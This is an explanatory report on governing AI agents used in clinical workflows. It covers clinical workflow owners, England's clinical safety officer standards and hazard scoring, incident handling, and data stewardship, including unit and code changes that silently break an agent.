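*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) points out that a system that performs well today may get worse after a model update, or fit badly into a workflow that has changed. The owner therefore has to keep deciding whether the agent should stay in use. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a new assessment, scaled to the change, after a new software version, a change in the data or patients, or a workflow redesign.

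A change of purpose is harder to notice because the software stays the same. The Mass General Brigham agent did so well against its minimum standards that the hospital is considering it for triage in the service that treats these side effects. But the team chose those standards for a biobank, where staff can still register a patient within the 96 hours allowed if the agent takes two days to report the case. If the agent misses the case, the biobank may lose a sample. In triage, a patient with an inflamed heart muscle, one of the side effects the agent looks for, could die during a two-day delay. The owner of the triage service would need to set new standards and run new tests.

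The owner also needs the authority to stop the agent. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a tool that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. Under the tool's governance plan, appointed clinical owners could halt its use if it behaved abnormally or raised safety concerns. The agent operations lead carries out the technical pause, and the owner decides how the work gets done in the meantime. If the results agent stops on a Monday, 300 results will need a human reader on Tuesday. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute workflow before launch for this reason. A clinic that has already moved its nurses to other work may keep running an agent it doubts because nobody is available to take over.

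Often no one is responsible for deciding when to retire an AI agent, because no event forces the decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* asks organisations to define who is responsible for retiring an AI system as well as for approving it. At Mass General Brigham, the lead oncologist was accountable for the agent's operational lifetime. A clinic could go further and let the agent's approval expire after a year unless the owner justifies renewing it.

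### Separating the owner from the overseer

In a white paper published by the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy in March 2026, Joyce and colleagues describe how a health system could organise these decisions. Each clinical AI tool has a deployment team with two kinds of owner. The *business owner*, or champion, knows the clinical workflow that the tool affects, and the *technology owner* knows the tool. If the hospital built the tool, the technology owner is often one of the developers. If a vendor supplied it, the hospital still needs its own technology owner, and some health systems appoint someone from the IT staff.

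A separate governance team oversees the deployment team, and the two should share no members if possible. Before launch, the deployment team defines the tool's purpose, assesses its risks, tests it, proposes how to monitor it and names the people responsible for each of these duties. The governance team reviews the plan, may ask for changes, and reports to the organisation's governance body. Health systems differ on which team monitors the tool after launch. When somebody changes jobs, the hospital has to reassign their accountability, or its list of responsible people may still name someone who left a year ago.

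The white paper also recommends a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in the organisation. Each entry should give the tool's purpose, its intended users, the conditions of use and who in the organisation is accountable for it. The inventory would show which tools have no accountable owner, but not whether the named owners have the time or authority to do the job.

Joyce and colleagues say that clear accountability for individual tools is essential and often lacking in practice. They based their white paper on a workshop in September 2025 and on calls with other health systems and people who influence policy. The 28 workshop participants came from health systems, technology companies, government agencies and other organisations. These are good sources on what arrangements exist and what experienced people worry about. But the white paper gives no count of tools without an accountable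 person, so "often" could mean a fifth of them or most of them. It also doesn't test whether separate teams prevent harm. One author works in Duke Health's AI governance programme, which the paper presents as an example, so its account of Duke is not independent.

### Why not the IT department or the vendor?

Although the IT department already runs the hospital's software, it should own a workflow only when the work belongs to IT, such as sorting reports of computer problems. In the results clinic, the IT department can tell whether the agent closed a task correctly according to its settings, but not whether a man with falling haemoglobin can safely wait six weeks. A clinician should therefore choose the settings. Otherwise, the agent will run on whatever the vendor or a technician chose at installation, and they will have made a clinical decision while thinking it was a technical one.

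A vendor is even less suited to the role. It doesn't control staffing at the clinic, may not know which laboratories the clinic's patients use, and usually loses revenue if the clinic stops using the agent. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes dividing accountability in proportion to operational control. Developers would answer for the model's design, institutions for local testing, workflow and monitoring, and physicians for their judgement in each case. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* likewise lets vendors supply documentation and updates but leaves local authorisation with the institution.

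Another option is to put one senior officer in charge of all AI tools. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, proposes a chief health AI officer who vets new tools, is the "operational home" for existing ones and phases out those that perform badly. Such an officer could spot a problem that affects several departments. But she can't know how every clinic follows up its patients, and she would be judging tools that she also runs, which Joyce and colleagues advise against. It makes more sense for her to oversee the workflow owners than to replace them.

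### The pressure to favour throughput

The best argument against making an operational manager the workflow owner is that she may care too much about volume. The head of a clinic answers for its waiting times, backlog and budget, and she probably wanted the agent to improve them. Most of the safeguards she can impose make those numbers worse. Excluding patients from the agent's workflow leaves more work for the nurses, longer checks slow the queue, and tasks that stay open look like a backlog.

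Little direct evidence shows how often owners give in to this pressure. Gallifant and colleagues report that the economic case for an AI tool had to convince the people who could veto the tool, typically heads of clinical services and finance directors, whose incentives may differ from those of frontline staff. This shows that people who control budgets can shape a project, but not that they trade safety for speed.

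*AI Governance in Health Systems*, an earlier Duke-Margolis paper (Parker, Economou and Silcox, 2024), draws on work with six American health systems and interviews with others. In some, the person who pays for a tool also decides whether to introduce or remove it. Some governance groups can veto a tool, but others can only make recommendations. If decision-makers still want a tool that the group advised against, the group may have to help reduce the risks instead. In hospitals where the governance team can only advise, its separation from the workflow owner offers limited protection if the owner is rushing to adopt a tool.

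Operational managers should keep the role because they control the staffing and the workflow, but a hospital can give someone without throughput targets, such as the clinical safety lead, the power to block a launch or stop the agent. It can also require the owner to report missed follow-ups alongside the time saved, and to give the governance body written reasons for any decision that goes against its advice.

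## What does the clinical safety lead do?

In the results clinic, the clinical safety lead should have asked what happens to a patient who never opens the agent's message. Her role is most developed in England, where two national standards require health organisations and their software suppliers to appoint a clinical safety officer.

### England's clinical safety officer

The DCB0129 standard applies to companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, clinics and care providers that deploy them. Both require the officer to be a senior clinician with a current professional registration, for example as a doctor or nurse, and training in clinical risk management, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* The training takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it online, according to *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*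 by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues.

A vendor can use one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital has to write its own, because the risk also depends on how the hospital uses the product. The vendor's safety officer might check whether the results agent misreads a haemoglobin value, while the hospital's safety officer checks whether anyone phones the patients who ignore their messages.

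Makers can also pass safety work on to the hospital. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that a maker must tell the hospital about any risk controls it is transferring, and the hospital must assess and implement them. For example, the agent's vendor might state in its documents that customers must follow up unread messages. If the clinic's officer overlooks that line, the clinic won't know it has to follow them up, and the vendor will believe it is doing so.

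Under its *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, which provides mental health and learning disability services, produces three documents for each system: a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report. The clinical safety officer and the chief clinical information officer both approve them. The safety officer then recommends whether the system should go live, but top management makes the decision and is accountable for patient safety. If a patient is harmed, the safety officer may have to defend the analysis, and the executives may have to defend the decision to launch.

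The United States appears to have no equivalent statutory post. ISO 14971, the international standard that device makers use to manage risk, requires a suitable clinician to take part but doesn't create a post like the English one. An American hospital can assign the same duties through its own policy, for example to a member of the deployment team that the Duke-Margolis white paper describes.

### The standards in 2026

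The standards date from 2009 and are still in force, with the current versions dating from 2018. Their legal status is less clear than some official guidance suggests. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells hospitals that compliance is "legally required". NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which is a weaker duty. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on IT suppliers.

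NHS England is revising the standards. It began a review in December 2024, partly because of AI (Digital Health, *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*, 2024). It then held 11 focus groups, all of which wanted the requirements to remain mandatory and named AI governance as a gap. NHS England also says the current standards don't adequately address the risks of AI. In a public consultation that closed on 11 September 2026, it asked whether the officer's post should remain, whether experienced staff without a professional registration could hold it, and whether the guidance should cover AI. It plans to publish a response before it changes anything.

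In 2025, NHS England's chief clinical information officer sent out a letter with separate advice on clinicians' responsibilities when using AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, say the letter showed that many clinicians were unaware of their legal obligations. They don't estimate how many, and both work commercially in this field. An agent that sends messages and closes tasks needs more safeguards than a scribe, because its mistakes can take effect before a clinician reads them.

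### Finding the hazards

The officer first decides whether a system needs a safety case. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust asks five questions, and a "yes" to any of them means the system needs one. The questions include whether the product affects how patients access services and whether wrong information from it could mislead a clinician. An agent that only books appointments would therefore need a safety case, even if the hospital regards booking as office work.

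The officer then runs a workshop with clinicians, IT staff, the project team, the manufacturer, and patients or carers. The group divides the workflow into small tasks and uses a list of prompts to ask what could go wrong with each. For the results agent, they might ask what would happen if it closed a task too early, closed the wrong patient's task, or left every task open. A carer may raise a problem the manufacturer doesn't know about, such as her father being unable to log in to the portal.

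The clinical safety lead can also identify hazards from past accidents. England's health safety investigators reviewed 63 of their own reports on electronic patient records and found that these systems can contribute to missed, delayed or incorrect care. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to safety, watchdog warns* describes a four-year-old who needed 1,520 units of a blood thinner but was prescribed 15,000.

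The officer enters each hazard in the hazard log with its causes, possible harm, controls and level of risk. One entry for the results clinic could read: "The agent closes a follow-up task although nobody has reached the patient." The causes would include patients who don't use the portal, an agent that counts a sent message as contact, and a button that lets the nurse approve the message and the task closure together. The possible harm is a late diagnosis of a serious illness.

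### Scoring the hazard

The officer scores each hazard by combining how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. This matrix comes from the NHS Standards Directory's *Core Information Standard*:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
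| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable. A score of 3 is undesirable, and the hospital may accept it only if reducing the risk further is impractical. A score of 2 is tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth, and a score of 1 needs no action.

"Major" covers the death or permanent disability of one patient, and "catastrophic" covers the same harm to several. Almost any fault in health software could kill somebody in extraordinary circumstances, so Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust tells its staff to score what is realistic. "Major" is a fair score for a late diagnosis in a clinic that handles thousands of abnormal results, because some of those patients will realistically have early cancers, even though the delay would do most patients with a slightly abnormal result little harm.

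Likelihood is harder to score because the matrix gives different scores depending on whether likelihood is judged per result or per year. In an invented example, the clinic handles 300 abnormal results on each of 250 working days, or 75,000 a year, and 5% of patients (3,750 people) don't open their message. If one in 1,000 of those patients has an illness that the delay makes much worse, about four patients a year suffer serious harm. The chance of serious harm from any single result is one in 20,000, which is "very low" and gives a tolerable score of 2, but serious harm to at least one patient over a year is almost certain, which gives a score of 5.

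The definitions in the matrix don't specify which period to use. A year is the better choice for an agent, because it repeats the same action thousands of times and a small chance of harm each time adds up. The lead should record the period in the log, because otherwise two people could follow the rules and still score the same hazard at opposite ends of the scale.

Teams also disagree about what the initial score should include. *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025), by the training company Safehand, reports that people interpret the terms "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in many ways. At the Tees trust, the initial score reflects only safeguards normally present in that kind of setting. The lead can't count the clinic's old worklist as one of them, because the agent now takes tasks off it.

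### Choosing controls and judging what remains

The lead now looks for controls and estimates how much each would help. The simplest is a warning on the nurse's screen, but a nurse with 96 seconds per message may not act on it. A stronger control is to phone every patient who hasn't opened the message after three days. The strongest is to block the agent from closing the task until the patient has attended a visit or spoken to a nurse. A booking alone isn't enough, because patients also miss appointments.

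Suppose that the phone calls reach nine in ten of these patients, and that the open tasks prompt staff to find nine in ten of the rest:

| Controls | Patients seriously harmed per year | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse approves the message and the agent closes the task | About 4 | Very high | 5 |
| A nurse also phones patients who haven't opened the message | About 0.4 | Medium | 3 |
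| The agent also can't close the task before a visit or conversation | About 0.04 | Low | 3 |

The last control cuts the harm by another nine-tenths, but the score stays at 3, so someone who looked only at the scores might drop the control as useless. The remaining risk is about one patient every 25 years. The lead could lower the score to 2 by calling this "very low" instead of "low", and will be tempted to if she is under pressure to approve the agent. If the log includes the estimate next to the rating, a reviewer can at least challenge her choice. At a score of 3, the lead has to explain why it would be impractical to reduce the risk further, for instance by no longer using the agent for results that might indicate cancer.

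Controls can create new hazards, and the Tees trust requires its staff to check for them. More open tasks make the worklist longer, so an urgent one may be harder to see. The phone calls also take a nurse two and a half hours a day, assuming 15 unopened messages and ten minutes per patient. If the workflow owner doesn't provide those hours, the control will be recorded in the log but not carried out.

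Before launch, the officer has to gather evidence that the controls are in place. To test the block on closing tasks, someone could leave a message unopened, tell the agent to close the task and check that the record system prevents it. For the phone calls, the evidence might be a staff rota and a written procedure. If a risk remains unacceptable after the Tees trust has taken every practicable measure, its top management weighs the expected benefit to patients against the harm. The trust expects this only in exceptional circumstances.

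### Writing and reopening the safety case

The safety case uses this work to show why the system is safe enough to release. At Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, the officer writes it and presents it to two committees. A safety case has to identify the product and its configuration, summarise the main hazards, explain how the officer checked the controls and state the remaining risk. For the results agent, the central claim might be that patients with abnormal results get follow-up at least as reliably as before. To support that claim, the clinic would need to know how reliable follow-up was before it introduced the agent, which many clinics may never have measured.

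After approval, the trust makes the system's clinical owner responsible for the documents, which must be updated at least every 12 months. A major change or incident also requires an update to the risk management plan. Each time the agent changes, the lead must work out which evidence the change affects, but she doesn't have to start again. A new model might write worse messages, so the clinic should test its drafts again. The block on closing tasks is part of the record system, so its earlier test still counts. This is a good reason to put the most important controls outside the model.

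### How many systems have a safety case?

Few systems in the NHS have the documents that the standards call for. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 organisations in February and March 2025, covering all NHS trusts and the regional boards that plan services. They asked how many digital systems each organisation used and how many had safety case reports from the maker, the organisation itself or both. Of the 204 that replied, 178 reported how many systems they used, for a total of 14,747. This total counts a product used by ten trusts ten times, because each trust needs its own safety case.

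| Safety case reports on file | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| From both the maker and the organisation | 17.3% |
| From the maker only | 8.7% |
| From the organisation only | 4.6% |
| None | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. In the median organisation, 25.6% of systems had both reports. Sixteen organisations had no recorded risk assessment for any system, while 13 had both reports for every system. One of those 13 was a trust with 50 systems, so full compliance is possible, at least for an organisation of that size.

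The study's best-known figure, more than 10,000 systems without documented assurance, is an extrapolation. Organisations identified 5,982 such systems among 8,536 in their replies, and the researchers applied a similar share to the rest. Organisations also counted in different ways, since some trusts reported three systems and one reported 1,115. Two of the researchers sell clinical safety services and could gain from stricter enforcement. The study didn't cover general practices or report AI products separately. Documentation alone also doesn't prove whether a system is safe, partly because some organisations make minimal changes to a template or adopt another hospital's safety case. Poor record-keeping may explain some of the missing documents, but a safety case is of little use after an accident if nobody can find it.

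A council of clinical safety officers has argued that old systems that have run for years without problems probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for a long time. A fault in the national breast screening system affected 122,000 women over nine years before anyone discovered or acted on it. Whichever side is right about old systems, a newly installed AI agent has no record of running for years without problems.

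Understaffing is part of the explanation. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports a follow-up analysis from August 2026, which found that NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent safety officers. The earlier study found an average of 107 systems per trust, which would give each full-time officer about 80. The real number is probably higher, because many officers do this work alongside another job. The researchers also found poor understanding of the standards and weak governance.

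HSSIB, the national body that investigates safety problems in health care, found in 2026 that no national mechanism oversees or enforces compliance with DCB0160. It recommended that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, include compliance with the standard in its assessments of electronic prescribing software.

### After an incident or near miss

Suppose an agent messages a patient about his blood test and he never sees the message. A nurse finds this out when she phones him about something else, and he comes in that week and suffers no harm. The lead should treat this near miss almost as seriously as an injury, because the same failure could have killed another patient. She should rank reports by how bad the harm could realistically have been and how many patients the fault could affect.

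She should look for those other patients first. The clinic can search for every task the agent closed while a message was unopened, and nurses can call the most urgent cases that day. Meanwhile, the lead asks the workflow owner and the agent operations lead to stop the agent from closing tasks, and has someone keep the record of what the agent read and did. She then compares the event with the hazard log. The team may have missed the hazard, scored it too low or relied on a control that failed, and each needs a different correction. She also tells the vendor, which has to reconsider its own risk assessment when customers report incidents. Finally, she updates the log and recommends whether the agent should continue.

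This process starts only if somebody reports a problem, and health workers underreport software problems. Oskrochi and colleagues cite research showing that staff may fear the consequences, lack the time or work in places that reward workarounds. Harm from software can also look like a mistake made elsewhere. In one case they list, an electronic record made by Cerner sent referrals, prescriptions and other orders to the wrong locations, where nobody carried them out. Investigators linked the fault to 149 cases of patient harm. Each missing order could easily have looked like an oversight by a doctor or a clerk.

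The same problems are probably worse with AI agents, although the research covers software in general and doesn't measure this. An agent's message can read well even when it misses the point. The patient may not know there was a result to follow up, and a nurse who reports the agent's mistake may also be reporting that she approved it. An incident form may record "missed follow-up" without mentioning the agent.

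The lead should therefore look for failures without waiting for reports, for example by checking a random sample of closed tasks every month. If the agent wrongly closes 2% of tasks, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of these errors, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. For a known hazard such as unopened messages, searching the whole record is better because it can find every case. Random samples are more useful for mistakes that nobody has thought of yet.

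### Can the lead stop a launch?

At Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, the clinical safety officer can't formally stop a launch. She can withhold her approval of the safety documents and recommend against going live, but top management decides. To protect her judgement, the trust doesn't give her delivery targets that could conflict with it.

Other features of the procedure weaken this protection. The chief clinical information officer belongs to the risk management team, approves its documents and also acts as the top management to which the team takes its problems. A safety officer who disagrees with him has to appeal to him or to the deputy chief information officer. Before a pilot or launch, one committee checks that staff have considered, started or approved a safety case, so a system might go live with an unfinished one. Other committees have to approve safety cases, and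 how well they protect patients depends on whether their members are willing to reject a project team's work.

Employers differ in how much independence they want the officer to have. Jobclerk's *Lead Clinical Safety Officer (CSO)*, an advertisement for a post at an NHS trust, asks the officer to "positively challenge project teams". IT Jobs Watch's *Clinical Safety Officer* advertises a job that involves "balancing patient safety with delivery pace", much closer to the workflow owner's task. The follow-up analysis found 11 organisations where the officer's duties were part of a senior leader's role, such as chief clinical information officer. A senior leader is harder to overrule, but may have little time for the work and may have promoted the system.

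In one NHS England assurance scheme, NHS England's own clinical safety group reviews a supplier's documents and issues a "Clinical Authority to Release", according to its publication *Clinical Safety*. A large hospital group could create a similar outside check by having an officer from one hospital review launches at another.

An absolute veto would also have a drawback. A lead who answers only for harm that the agent causes has little reason to consider the harm from not using it, such as results that wait a week for a nurse to read them. She also doesn't control the budget or staff that would make either option safer. A reasonable compromise is to let the lead hold a launch or suspend the agent at once, and let only an executive senior to the workflow owner reverse either decision. The executive would have to record which risk she is accepting and why. The lead then wouldn't have to answer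 for a launch that she opposed.

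## What does the data steward look after?

The man with the falling haemoglobin had an earlier result at another laboratory, but the agent couldn't see it and proceeded as if there were none. The data steward should know which laboratories send results to the clinic, under which names, and how late. In a hospital she may be a health information manager or a clinical informatician, and in a small clinic the practice manager may do the job. In CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a roadmap from an American coalition for health AI, data management covers what goes into an AI tool and what comes out, including the quality and origin of the data, patients' consent and agreements with vendors.

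### What a field means

A computer can't interpret a haemoglobin result of "13" without the unit. Most laboratories identify their tests with codes from LOINC, the dominant international system. Each code combines six attributes, including the substance measured, the method and the type of sample. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* explains that the information needed to choose the right code is rarely all in one place. The test's name may be just "glucose", while other fields show whether the sample was blood or urine.

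Two hospitals can also apply the same standard differently. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) notes that hospitals may use different LOINC codes for clinically equivalent tests, and that even a single dataset can contain mislabelled units. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* found that German university hospitals wrote the same unit in several ways, such as "mg/dL" and "mg / dL". A program that compares text exactly would treat these as two units, even though a nurse wouldn't notice the difference.

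The steward therefore keeps a dictionary of every field the agent reads or writes, recording its meaning, unit and source, and who can change it. The dictionary has to cover administrative fields too. In the results clinic, "closed" could mean that a nurse has spoken to the patient or only that the agent has sent a message.

An agent can misread a field without producing an error. *Ascent* (2026) describes a system that 36 users called 13,002 times to analyse clinical databases between July and September 2026. Some queries ran successfully but used the wrong unit, vocabulary or group of patients. The warning signs were clinical, such as implausible zeros or counts that doctors wouldn't expect. These were research queries, which an analyst can rerun, but an agent that writes to patients may have sent the message before anyone notices the mistake.

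### Missing and old data

If the agent finds no earlier haemoglobin result, the patient may not have been tested, or the result may be in a system the agent can't reach. The steward can't connect every laboratory, but she can have the agent show "no earlier result available" on the nurse's screen instead of a blank. She can also estimate how often the agent misses results by asking a sample of patients where they had blood tests in the past two years and comparing their answers with what the agent can see.

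Old data can mislead in a similar way. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) examined a model that warns intensive care staff in Bern, Switzerland, of circulatory and respiratory failure. The model's predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory result aged from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. This pattern was visible only in the model's records, not to staff at the bedside. The steward and the clinical safety lead could set a maximum age for each kind of data the results agent uses, after which the agent has to ask a nurse.

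### When the laboratory changes something

Suppose the clinic's laboratory replaces its computer system over a weekend without telling the clinic. The old system reported haemoglobin in grams per decilitre and the new one reports it in grams per litre, so 13 becomes 130. A fixed rule requires the clinic's agent to escalate any haemoglobin below 7. On Monday a patient's result is 65, a dangerously low 6.5 in the old unit. Since 65 is more than 7, the agent doesn't escalate it and drafts a routine message.

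Alternatively, the laboratory might keep the unit but change the test's code. Because the agent looks up earlier results by code, it would find none and treat a steep fall as a first, slightly low value.

The model hasn't changed in either case. If the vendor runs its usual tests on stored records, the agent will pass, because those records still have the old codes and units. The steward has to check the incoming data instead:

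| Change | Effect on the agent | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| New unit | Dangerous values don't trigger escalation | Hold any result whose unit isn't in the dictionary, and compare the day's median with last month's |
| New code | Earlier results seem not to exist | Count results per code every day and list unknown codes |
| New test kit, same unit and code | Values shift slightly | Compare the spread of values with that in the period when the clinic tested the agent |
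| Delayed feed | The agent relies on old results | Compare the time of the sample with the time the agent reads the result |

A held result has to go to a nurse, or the check will cause missed follow-ups. The steward can also watch the agent's behaviour. If it normally escalates three results a day, the chance of a day with none is about one in 20, and the chance of two in a row is about one in 400. Watching for such days could reveal a change nobody had thought to look for, but only after two days of missed escalations. A faster test is to send a dangerous result for a fictional patient through the whole system every morning. It has to start in the laboratory's system, because a test that starts inside the clinic would still use the old unit.

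Clalit, an Israeli health service, caught a change of this kind in the data for a model described by Noori and colleagues. The model uses 48 pieces of information to choose which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new kit for measuring lactate dehydrogenase, a blood marker of tissue damage. Automatic monitoring of the model's inputs detected the shift in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit. In a simulation, 18 months of uncorrected drift moved the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for about 1% of patients. The effect was small, so the case is better evidence that monitoring can find such a change than that the change was dangerous.

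An alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. It stopped working when the drug's internal code changed in another system, and nobody noticed for years. The consultancy ThinkReliability dates the failure from 2009 to February 2013, and Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports that a researcher found it by chance while demonstrating the software. The researchers also surveyed other health systems, and nearly all had experienced malfunctions in such software, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, although only 29 medical information officers took part.

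Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found that updates to codes and values were a recurring cause of malfunctions across organisations. Even a routine update of the coding standard can cause them. *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* reports that several codes were affected when laboratories in Taiwan moved to a newer version of LOINC. The alerts in the 2018 study were much simpler than AI agents, but agents depend on the same codes.

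### Text the agent has written

The agent also adds to the record, and other people may rely on what it writes as evidence. In the results clinic, it might write "mild, stable anaemia" in a note. If a doctor later copies the phrase into a referral, the specialist may take it for a colleague's judgement. The agent may also read its own phrase when the next result arrives and treat it as confirmation.

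A useful label names the agent and its version, links each statement to its source, and shows whether anyone reviewed the text. It should distinguish "drafted by the agent, approved by a nurse" from "written by a nurse", because approving a message to a patient is different from making a diagnosis. The label also has to stay with the text when someone copies it, so the record system should store authorship in a separate field that is copied too, not just in small print under the note. The steward can then tell the agent not to use agent-written statements as evidence and to go back to the original result.

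Noori and colleagues propose a standard log of each model use that would record the model's version, inputs and output, and who or what requested the use. The agent operations lead would run such a log. Doctors rarely read logs, so the label also has to appear in the patient's record.

In *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, Yang and Ha (2026) propose keeping AI text out of the final record until it passes checks for statements the source doesn't support, omitted signs of high risk, language that sounds like a diagnosis, privacy problems and missing sections. If a check finds a problem, the text stays a draft until a person edits it, rejects it, escalates it or assesses the patient further.

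Yang and Ha applied simple automatic rules to 139 counselling-session summaries written by a Korean language model. The rules flagged possible unsupported content in 41% of the summaries and at least one problem of any kind in 91%. No clinician judged whether the flags were right, so these are not confirmed errors. But if staff had to review every flagged summary, they would have almost as much to review as with no check at all. The framework is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it makes care safer.

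### What the agent may see

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires American hospitals to use, disclose and request only the minimum patient information necessary for the purpose. Exceptions include information a provider requests or receives for treatment, so the clinic can ask the other laboratory for the man's old results without first working out the minimum it needs.

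The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests, but not use inside the clinic. For internal use, the clinic has to decide which staff need which categories of information, and it can allow access to a whole record if it can justify this. The clinic can sensibly apply the rule to an agent by giving it no more access than a person would need for the same task. An agent that only books visits needs contact details and the type of appointment, while the results agent also needs earlier results, medicines and recent notes.

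In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect data for specified purposes and limit it to what those purposes require. This limit has no general exception for treatment. The GDPR also prohibits processing health data unless a listed ground applies, such as providing health care under a duty of professional secrecy. The United Kingdom has kept largely the same rules. A European hospital can still give an agent a patient's full history if the task requires it, but it should be able to explain why.

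Giving the agent too little access can also harm patients. If the steward withholds oncology notes to protect privacy, the agent may write a reassuring message to someone whose blood count is falling because of chemotherapy. The steward should record a reason for withholding or allowing each category of data, and have the clinical safety lead review the list.

### Who decides whether a vendor may reuse the data?

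A vendor may want to keep patients' data to improve its product. The hospital decides in its contract with the vendor whether to allow this, but it can't permit what the law forbids. Under HIPAA, the vendor may use patient data only as the contract or the law allows. HIPAA no longer applies once data is properly de-identified, but the vendor needs the hospital's permission to de-identify it for its own purposes. Under the GDPR, the vendor has to follow the hospital's documented instructions. If it decides to train its own product on the data, it takes on its own legal responsibility for that use and needs a separate legal basis.

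Europe is adding another route. Under the European Health Data Space, a regulation due to apply to most secondary uses of health data from March 2029, companies will be able to apply to a public body for a permit to use the data for purposes that include training algorithms. If the body grants a permit, hospitals will have to supply the data. Patients will have a right to opt out.

Inside the hospital, the steward should advise on reusing data but not approve it alone. A vendor might offer a lower price in return for data. An executive or the governance body should be accountable for accepting that trade, though the steward can specify the conditions. For data outside HIPAA, CHAI recommends agreements that define permitted uses, keep the data shared to a minimum, ban attempts to re-identify patients and give the organisation a right to audit. These terms also suit a contract for an AI agent.

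### The clinic's inputs and the vendor's training data

The data steward is responsible for what the clinic gives the agent, and the vendor is responsible for the data it used to build the model. The steward usually can't inspect the training data, but she can ask the vendor which patients the data covered, how it defined the important terms and whether it had the right to use the data. CHAI's risk tool rates a product as high risk on transparency if the customer has no access to the training data or to any description of it.

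After an agent makes an error, the clinic can rerun the task with a complete and correct version of the record. If the agent still gets the task wrong, the problem is probably in the model or its instructions. If it gets the task right, the steward should look at the original inputs.

Some failures lie between the two. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* describes how Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed worse at a new site, partly because the site defined sepsis more carefully. Each dataset could be accurate by its own definition, so the vendor has to disclose its definition and the steward has to compare it with the clinic's.

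### Projects that ran into poor data

There are few detailed accounts of agents failing because of data. In *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Successfully Deploying Healthcare Agentic AI*, McHugh and Higley (2026) say that a health system's multi-year effort to introduce a scheduling agent faltered because of poor data infrastructure. The two consultants attribute the case to a Microsoft study but don't name the health system or say what was wrong with its data.

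Microsoft and The Health Management Academy surveyed and interviewed senior executives at American health systems for the study, which was published in *NEJM AI*. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* and The Health Management Academy's *The Readiness Gap*, which summarise the results, both identify data infrastructure as something health systems need to improve, but neither mentions the failed scheduling agent. The case is therefore second-hand, and it is too vague to show what a steward could have done differently. Few agents were in daily use at the time (3% of respondents had deployed them, according to Microsoft), which may be one reason there are so few failures to study.

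McHugh and Higley also cite a more successful project from the same study, a pilot of several agents for tumour boards (the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment). The pilot worked only after the health system had combined imaging, pathology and genetic data on one platform.

Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham told Walsh that an agent works like an assembly line, which jams when data is unlabelled or inaccessible. Staff can at least notice a jam, but in the results clinic the agent kept working when the laboratory changed its unit.

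### Accountable for data that others create

The steward rarely manages the people who produce the data. The laboratory director, who may work for a separate company, chooses test kits and computer systems and answers for their accuracy and cost. Doctors write the notes, and reception staff enter the phone numbers. Improving the data also makes more work for these departments, while others get the benefit. A receptionist who takes an extra minute to check a phone number makes her own queue longer but saves time for the nurse who later has to reach the patient.

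The steward can have authority over what the agent does with these departments' data, including the power to disconnect a source or send its results to a nurse. Giving her control over all the departments themselves would be unrealistic, and she isn't qualified to choose a test kit. The hospital can also require the laboratory to give two weeks' notice of changes to codes, units and kits, and to send sample results for testing. An outside laboratory's contract should include these requirements. If a department refuses, an executive above both sides has to decide.

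The data steward's accountability should match her powers. If the laboratory changes a unit of measurement without notice, she has to explain whether her checks caught the change and how quickly she acted, and the laboratory director has to explain why the laboratory gave no notice. Meanwhile, nurses read the results by hand under the workflow owner's substitute plan, which gives the steward time to find out what changed before she reconnects the laboratory.

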